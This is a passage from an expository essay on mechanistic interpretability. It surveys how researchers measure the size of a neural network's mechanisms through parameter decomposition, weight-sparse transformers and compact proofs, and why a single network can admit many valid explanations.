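We can apply the measure to the two networks for addition modulo 5 from the background section, leaving the biases fixed as Braun and colleagues do. In the table network, each stored answer can be its own component, made of one unit's incoming weights (rank one) and its outgoing weight (rank one), which gives a total of 2. In the rule network, the three working units have identical incoming weights, so they fit into one component, which also gives a total of 2. For any pair of numbers whose answer isn't zero, the measure is therefore the same whether the network looks up the answer or calculates it. The networks differ only in how many components they need to cover all the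 pairs, with 20 for the table and one for the rule.

### Toy models with known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they could work out in advance. One network squeezes five inputs, few of them active at once, into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The five columns of the matrix W, one for each input, point to the corners of a pentagon. When only one input is active, only its column matters, so the five columns are the natural components. Standard matrix factorisations split a matrix with two rows into at most two pieces, so they can't find these components. APD found all five, but they were about 10% too short.

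Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper and its test stricter. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) works as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces called subcomponents. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. For each input, small extra networks predict every subcomponent's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1.
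3. It multiplies each subcomponent by g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount.
4. Training penalises any change in the network's output, and also penalises high values of g.

The full loss has four terms: one for matching the original weights, one for matching the output under random ablations in all layers, one for matching it under random ablations in a single layer, and one for keeping g small. A subcomponent counts as unimportant only if the output stays about the same when that subcomponent is partially removed in many random combinations with others.

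The table compares the recovered components with the true columns of W. A direction score of 1 is a perfect match, and the length is relative to the true column.

| Toy network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden numbers | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A second toy network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 hidden units, so each unit has to help compute several functions. Both methods split the matrix leading into the hidden units into 100 pieces, one for each function. APD also split the matrix leading out of them into about 100 components, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that are always active together, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is right and APD's is wrong because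 k was poorly chosen.

This greatly changes the description length. If each of APD's pieces had rank one, an input with one active function would have a description length of 2, compared with 51 under SPD's answer. The researchers didn't know the correct answer beforehand, since they had considered both possibilities for that matrix. SPD's results also depend on its settings. When the penalty on importance was too low, several subcomponents jointly computed one function, and when it was too high, SPD split the rank-50 component into too many pieces and reproduced the output badly. Researchers can recognise these failures in a toy network, but in a language model they have no known correct decomposition to compare against.

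SPD also recovered functions whose hidden units were spread over two or three layers. APD had recovered functions spread over two layers, but with more errors, and had difficulty with three.

### Ruling out invented components

A set of components can reproduce every output without reflecting how the network works. For the rule network, we could invent a separate component for each pair of numbers. The component for 3 and 4 gives a unit a weight of 1 from the input "first number is 3" and an outgoing weight of 2, so it outputs the correct answer, 2. The component for 3 and 1 does the same with an outgoing weight of 4. A final component, which is never active, makes up the difference between the sum of these components and the network's real weights.

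Each invented component works alone, but the components interfere with one another. If the input is 3 and 4 and both components are on, the incoming weight is 2 and the outgoing weight is 6, so the network outputs 12. The table network's real components pass this test because the unit for 3 and 1 stays at zero when the input is 3 and 4. Ablating components in every combination therefore distinguishes a lookup table that the network contains from one that the researcher made up.

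Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a general version of this argument to justify a stricter method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random ablations can miss the rare combinations that do damage, so VPD also searches for them. It uses gradients to find how much to shrink each unimportant subcomponent to make the output as wrong as possible, then trains the decomposition to withstand these ablations.

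VPD also changes the measure of simplicity. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, so rank alone gives no reason to separate them. The new penalty grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is needed. If it is needed N times at full importance, it costs

N · log₂(1 + N)

One subcomponent that is needed eight times has a penalty of about 25, while two that are each needed four times have a combined penalty of about 19. Splitting a subcomponent that does two jobs therefore lowers the total penalty, provided that each half is needed only for its own job.

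### Parameter decomposition in a language model

To test VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, excluding those that convert tokens to and from numbers, into subcomponents. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only 9,972, with an average of 205 active at each position in a text. Specifying which 205 are active takes about 1,400 bits per position, not including a description of what each one does.

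The 205 subcomponents don't fully reproduce the model. The table shows the loss on new text for several ways of running the decomposition. For each loss, it also shows what fraction of its training compute the original model had used when it reached that loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
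| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training. Whatever the model learned in the remaining seven eighths is either missing from the active subcomponents or distorted by them.

Adversarial ablation gives worse results, and a long enough search can find a combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose ablation wrecks the output. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320.

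Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that people are likely to perform. Many tiny interactions that hardly matter separately can add up when an adversary selects them, so requiring complete robustness could rule out a short description that works in nearly every realistic case. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

The size of a mechanism can depend heavily on the test used to measure it. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that predicts the bracket when everything else is turned off, but it fails completely when an adversary can partly restore the subcomponents they removed. For the same bracket straight after "u", pruning against an adversary left 162 subcomponents.

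The easier test can also miss parts that the model needs. Removing the attention outputs of the model's second layer at the last position lowers the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In a network circuit that the researchers had pruned against an adversary, the same removal lowers it to 0.021 while the adversary is active. But when everything outside the circuit is off, the probability stays at about 1.000 after the removal, which would suggest that the second layer's attention is unnecessary. The circuit on its own also gives the bracket a much higher probability than the model it is supposed to explain.

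There is some direct evidence that individual subcomponents do what they seem to do. Bushnaq and colleagues took one that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed its output to favour the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects. The researchers also say they picked an easy case.

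They also acknowledge that VPD minimises a proxy for simplicity. It finds short descriptions of the weights needed to process an input, but even a few weights can interact in complicated ways through a nonlinearity. There is not yet a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

### Counting connections in a sparse network

Researchers can train a network whose mechanisms are easier to isolate than those of an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They started with a dense network. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

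They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit in the network that reaches a loss of 0.15. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, this corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. To find the circuit, they trained an on-off switch for each node, penalising both errors and the number of nodes left on. They held each switched-off node at its average value over the training data.

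A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, so a neuron connected to one read location and one write location makes three nodes and two edges. Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by its number of edges and take the geometric mean over the tasks, so that one huge circuit doesn't dominate the average. The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505.

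The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on Python code. Counting edges leaves out the bits needed to identify each edge among the possible connections, but that number changes little with network size. Identifying one weight takes about 30 bits in a network with a billion possible weights and 27 bits in one a tenth as large.

The network's circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model chooses the matching mark. The four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them, so the components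 may also take part in other behaviour.

A second network circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It has a detector for opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the preceding text, and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates them. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the circuit treats the list as flat.

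Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the full model, which failed to close long nested lists correctly. They also made the model add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a low loss on the task used for pruning.

Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full network severely harms the network's performance, so the nodes are necessary as well as sufficient in this test. But holding the other nodes at their averages is only one kind of ablation. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing, which replaces internal values with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

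### When sparsity changes the model

The 16-fold difference is between two networks that have the same overall loss but may solve the tasks in different ways. It shows that sparse training produces small circuits, but it doesn't show that a dense model's mechanisms are 16 times as complicated.

The choice of nodes could account for some of the difference. A rotation of the residual stream can make sparse weights look dense, so a mechanism that looks large when measured in neurons and channels might be small in other coordinates. Parameter decomposition is a way to search for such coordinates. Sparse training instead makes the model's computations more likely to align with the neurons and channels that the researchers count.

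*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of the dense model Pythia-70m. The paper treats sparse models as a testbed for developing methods for dense models until someone finds suitable coordinates for the dense ones.

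Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed gives smaller circuits but also makes the model less capable, with a higher loss on Python code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and a lower loss. Sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

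To study an existing dense model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it with "bridges", which translate between the two models' internal values before every attention and feed-forward layer. In one test, the dense model read a string opening with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark then rose steeply. In another test, changing a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

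Both results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information in corresponding places. They don't show that the dense model has a network circuit of the same size, because the dense model could use the information in a more complicated way. The failure on long nested lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability, which is further evidence of similarity.

### The length of a proof

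Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed measuring an explanation of a trained network by how it helps to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number. One can always prove this by running the network on every input, which requires no understanding of the network but takes a long time. Someone who knows how the network works can prove it by checking fewer cases.

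Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and a brute-force proof runs the network on all of them. If the network is made only of the rule's three units, a proof can instead check its 684 weights and biases against the formula, and algebra then covers every pair. The rule therefore shortens the proof, although the count of active ranks did not reveal it.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward part. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the average accuracy is 99.92%. The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 20 gets roughly 53% of the attention even when the other three numbers are all 19.

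A proof in their sense consists of a program that takes the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy is at least that number. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program. They don't require a particular accuracy in advance, so each proof has two scores, its length and the accuracy it guarantees. Wherever the explanation doesn't specify something, the program has to allow for the worst possible case. This is stricter than holding parts at their averages or using VPD's search, which may fail to find the worst case.

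The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. The network is right on the input 5, 9, 2, 7 if it is right on all inputs that contain only 9, 7 and one of the other numbers, such as 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. Shorter proofs avoid checking even these combinations by taking the worst case for each part of the network separately.

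The table lists some of the 102 kinds of proof they tried. The unexplained dimensions are the numbers one would still have to measure for a full description of the network's behaviour, if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were correct. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
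|---|---|---|---|
| brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| below cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| below cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| below cubic, with the most simplified attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the lost points measure behaviour that the explanation can't guarantee.

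The averaging trick uses an understanding of the network and can improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 0 and 10 when the largest number is odd, and 10 and 0 when it is even. The total is always 10, but taking each part's minimum separately guarantees only a total of at least 0. If we know the second part depends mainly on the largest number, we can add its average for each largest number to the first part before taking the minimum, which raises the guarantee to 10.

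How well an explanation fits the network also affects the accuracy a proof can guarantee. Some proofs treat the table of attention scores as having rank one, which is only approximately true, since its largest component is about 620 times the size of the next. Among the trained networks, those closer to rank one had higher guaranteed accuracy for proofs of the same length. However, even in the group of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one explained only about 40% of the variation.

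Later work used proofs to judge explanations of other networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine rearrangements of four or five objects. Its new explanation led to proofs that were shorter and guaranteed higher accuracy than those based on earlier explanations, which is evidence that it captures more of the mechanism. The well-known trigonometric explanation of modular addition had left the feed-forward layer unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that this layer carries out numerical integration, and supports the claim with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them.

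All these proofs concern small networks trained on mathematical tasks. Language models have many more layers, and worst-case errors grow quickly from one step to the next. A hundred unrelated errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, but without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a single layer. When they simplified the matrices behind the attention scores one at a time, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case.

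## Whether a network has a single mechanism to measure

The methods for measuring the size of a mechanism assume that the network has one particular mechanism. Modular addition is the best-known case where researchers found one. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using a fraction of the possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, but it got the others right only after much more training. Around that time, regular waves appeared in its weights, and the researchers used them to work out how it adds.

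### Two ways to add on a circle

The network places each number a at an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It uses several circles with different values of k, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine. To add a and b, the middle layers combine these values through identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

The last step gives every candidate answer c a score, summed over the circles:

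score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

Each circle adds 1 to the score of the right answer. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is one too high would still score 0.998. With k = 14, 35 and 52 together, the right answer scores 3 and that wrong answer scores −0.62. Ablations confirmed that the network relies on these steps.

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that add in another way. On a clock face numbered from 0 to 11, the numbers are 30° apart, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. To add them, the first method adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The other method takes the point halfway between 5 and 9, which lies in the direction 210°. The pair 1 and 1 also sums to 2, and its halfway point is in the opposite direction, at 30°. Every pair that sums to 2 modulo 12 has its halfway point on the same line through the centre, so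 the network only has to find which line the point is on.

This fails for 1 and 7. They are on opposite sides of the clock, so their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet. Extra circles solve the problem, but the scores still depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

score(c) = Σ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Networks of both kinds can give the same answer to every sum, so only a measure of the mechanism can distinguish them. But the extra factor affects the scores, so the two networks compute the same function only if "function" means the top answer and not the full list of scores.

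Zhong and colleagues also found networks that run several such methods in parallel.

### Testing an algorithm by intervention

If several explanations fit one network equally well, it is unclear which mechanism to measure. Two networks with different mechanisms don't pose this problem, because each can be measured separately. To find out whether several explanations fit, we need a test for when a network implements an algorithm. The usual test is causal abstraction, which matches each intermediate variable of the algorithm with some part of the network's activity, then checks that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the matched part affects the network's output.

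*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four items, split into a left pair and a right pair. The answer is yes if both pairs contain equal items or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether the left two items are equal, checks the right two, and then compares the results.

For red, red, blue, blue, both pairs are equal, so the answer is yes. For red, green, blue, yellow, neither pair is equal, so the answer is also yes. If we run the algorithm on the first input but replace its result for the left pair with the one from the second input, it compares "unequal" with "equal" and outputs no, although each input by itself gives yes. If the network implements this algorithm, transplanting the corresponding activity from its run on the second input into its run on the first should also change its output to no.

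If v is the algorithm's variable and h the matching activity, the condition for inputs x and x′ is

A(x, with v set to v(x′)) = N(x, with h set to h(x′))

where A is the algorithm's answer and N is the network's. The share of swaps that satisfy it is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Researchers can look for the matching activity in a transformed version of a layer's activity, not just in sets of neurons. They apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the layer's activity, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then convert everything back. The map can be a simple rotation or a reversible neural network, which is far more flexible.

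### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, the parity of two bits. The network was small enough for them to run every part of it as a separate circuit, and 85 of these circuits gave the right answer for every input.

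Méloux and colleagues then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Often more than one gate fits. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both input bits are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count everything above ½ as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if we count only values above 1½, it computes AND. They kept every reading consistent with the gates before it, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

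They also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that match it. They tried only two formulas for exclusive-or and found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both formulas had such placements, so the intervention test did not single out one algorithm or one location.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

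The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The whole network is also a perfect circuit by Méloux and colleagues' definition, so some of the 85 circuits contain others. They also tested each circuit by removing everything else, which is a weaker test than the adversarial ablations in the previous section. But the 159 placements passed an intervention test, and two different formulas for the same network can't be dismissed as double counting.

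It is less clear what this means for large models, where nobody can list all the explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last few small layers. They found 3,209 valid circuits there, and each could be joined to any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result. If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

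- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- Some activity in each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

This is because activity that differs for every input identifies the input. A flexible enough map can identify the input from the activity, look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and convert each swap into activity that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

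The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments the maps also fitted networks that couldn't. On the task with two pairs, the most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. In a second task, the model completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict "Juana". The algorithm tested here checks the order in which the names appear. Of the Pythia models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size.

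In practice, one algorithm for the first task, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it. More importantly, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that the map had not seen in training, so testing on new names catches some of these false matches.

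### Disorder behind correct outputs

The non-uniqueness results allow too many tidy explanations. Other researchers have looked inside networks that give correct outputs and found nothing tidy.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One can also view each hidden neuron as a picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. The second had the same layout but was trained with SGD, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull.

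In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through to the output. Changing one weight can open the mouth or close one eye. In the network trained by SGD, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides match only at the output. Changing a weight distorts the whole face. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured and entangled: fractured because the network handles one regularity in separate pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

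The disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues also examined the main directions of variation in the trained network's activity and changed its weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. This matters because a rotation can hide structure, so a network that looks disordered in one set of coordinates might be orderly in another.

The comparison is still a special case. SGD trained on every pixel, so there were no new inputs on which a network that used symmetry could have done better. Nanda's network, by contrast, did have pairs outside its training data, and its final method was orderly. The bred network's history was also unusual, because its ancestors produced symmetrical images long before they produced skulls, and it inherited that symmetry. Kumar and colleagues think this order of discovery matters, and they cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary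 algorithm produced more bloated networks when it was used to reproduce a target image directly.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence for large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials, but failed every time with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as clear evidence of separate mechanisms for adding. A single mechanism could also produce this result if it received less accurate numbers when the text was about birds. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, which they say could mean either that it has a unified method or that its separate methods cover more cases.

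In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four language models short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit that retained 96% of the model's performance when they held the rest of the model at its average activations. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough for each operation.

Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a feature of one operand, such as whether it is even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to rules of this kind. Each rule slightly raises the right answer's score, and together they usually make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules seem to work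 independently and in no particular order.

Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applies to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from the rules relevant to each problem, brought accuracy close to zero throughout training. This is good evidence that the neurons matter. The evidence that they form only a collection is weaker, because the researchers chose the types of rule themselves, as they acknowledge. They also studied only models that represent a number such as 226 as a single token, and models that represent it digit by digit may work differently.

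### Missing structure or missed structure?

Later work suggests that some of the heuristics are parts of a method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that language models add by a method similar to the one for modular addition. The two accounts may describe some of the same neurons. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 looks like a heuristic, but a ReLU that kept only the peaks of a wave repeating every ten numbers would produce the same pattern. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves are involved, but think they are only part of a more complex mechanism.

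Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly split the calculation when it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at about 92, and another computed its last digit, 5. Kumar and colleagues list the estimate among their examples of heuristics. But the two results together give 95, so in this case at least the paths combine into a method, though not the one taught in school.

Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks often capture real patterns, but spread them over fragments that are each reliable only locally. He counts a pattern as real if it has a description that is shorter than a list of the data and predicts much better than chance. The arithmetic neurons seem to fit this account. Only 3,200 neurons handle the roughly 500,000 additions whose numbers and result all lie between 0 and 1,000. However, each neuron has thousands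 of weights, so if we count weights instead of rules, it is much less clear that the mechanism is shorter than a table of the additions.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that two representations can produce the same outputs and still respond differently to interventions. In these terms, the network trained on the skull lacks a shared part that controls both sides of the face. It could still have some other regularity that nobody has thought to look for.

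Furman thinks that neural networks look messy because researchers examine them at the wrong level, and he offers this as a general reason for caution. He cites a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor that ran old Atari games. They could record from single transistors, or disable them and see which games failed, but this didn't reveal how the chip worked. The chip was running programs, but subroutines and variables have no simple counterpart among the transistors, and one transistor can help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound.

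The analogy is weak because people designed the chip to run programs, so we know that it does, but nobody has such independent knowledge about a trained network. If every failure to find a program can be blamed on looking at the wrong level, those failures are weak evidence against the claim that the network runs one.

How much a failed search should count against hidden structure depends on the method. Suppose a method never reports structure where there is none. If it finds existing structure nine times out of ten, a failed search reduces the odds that structure exists to a tenth of their earlier value. If it finds existing structure only one time in ten, the odds fall only to nine tenths of their earlier value. Furman argues that current methods are closer to the second case. He may be right, but that isn't evidence for a hidden program, and he turns to indirect evidence, such as how well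 networks generalise.

Finding a mechanism can be as uninformative as failing to find one. Using their most flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to Pythia models with random weights as well as to trained ones, so such a match is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. Researchers can estimate how often a method misses a real mechanism or reports a spurious one by testing it on networks with known mechanisms and on networks with random weights.

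### Choosing among explanations

One response to the surplus of explanations is to restrict the alignment maps, usually to linear ones. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the fit of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability as it learned the task with names, while an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly from the start. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

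Allowing only linear maps can also hide mechanisms that a network has. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, though it reports no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. It also notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps from brain activity to models are too permissive or too strict. Restricting the maps therefore assumes something about how networks store information, and the test can't confirm that assumption.

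Another response is to prefer the shortest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and because one extra node seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Choosing the shortest explanation also requires a definition of simplicity. Exclusive-or can be computed as "a or b, but not both", which takes four gates (OR, AND, NOT and another AND), or as "a without b, or b without a", which takes five. If negation is free, as in many definitions of circuit size, both take three. If exclusive-or is itself an allowed gate, the shortest explanation has one gate and describes no inner workings.

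The length of the alignment map should count too. Otherwise, a short algorithm with an enormous map would score better than a longer algorithm that researchers can read directly from the neurons. In the 410-million-parameter model, maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only as training advanced, so if map length counted, the claim that the trained model contains the algorithm would score better than the same claim about the random model. But researchers would have to decide how many extra bits of map a one-point gain in accuracy justifies, and which language to describe the map in. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to make this trade-off.

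Even a perfect measure of length might not select the explanation people want. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed description of one skull needn't have a separate part for the jaw, although such a part would be useful for drawing other skulls.

It may be better to accept several explanations and choose between them by purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics treat different quantities as basic but make identical predictions. To change a model's behaviour, a researcher needs a place where an edit works, and it does no harm if there are three. Predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs requires more care, because explanations that fit all the inputs tested so far may predict different behaviour on others, which can then be used to test them.

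Measuring a network doesn't always require a unique explanation of it. For example, many binary trees compute the parity of eight bits, but they all have the same number of gates, so the choice of tree affects the depth we measure but not the size. Researchers who can't identify a single mechanism could still report the smallest and largest values among the explanations that pass a stated test.
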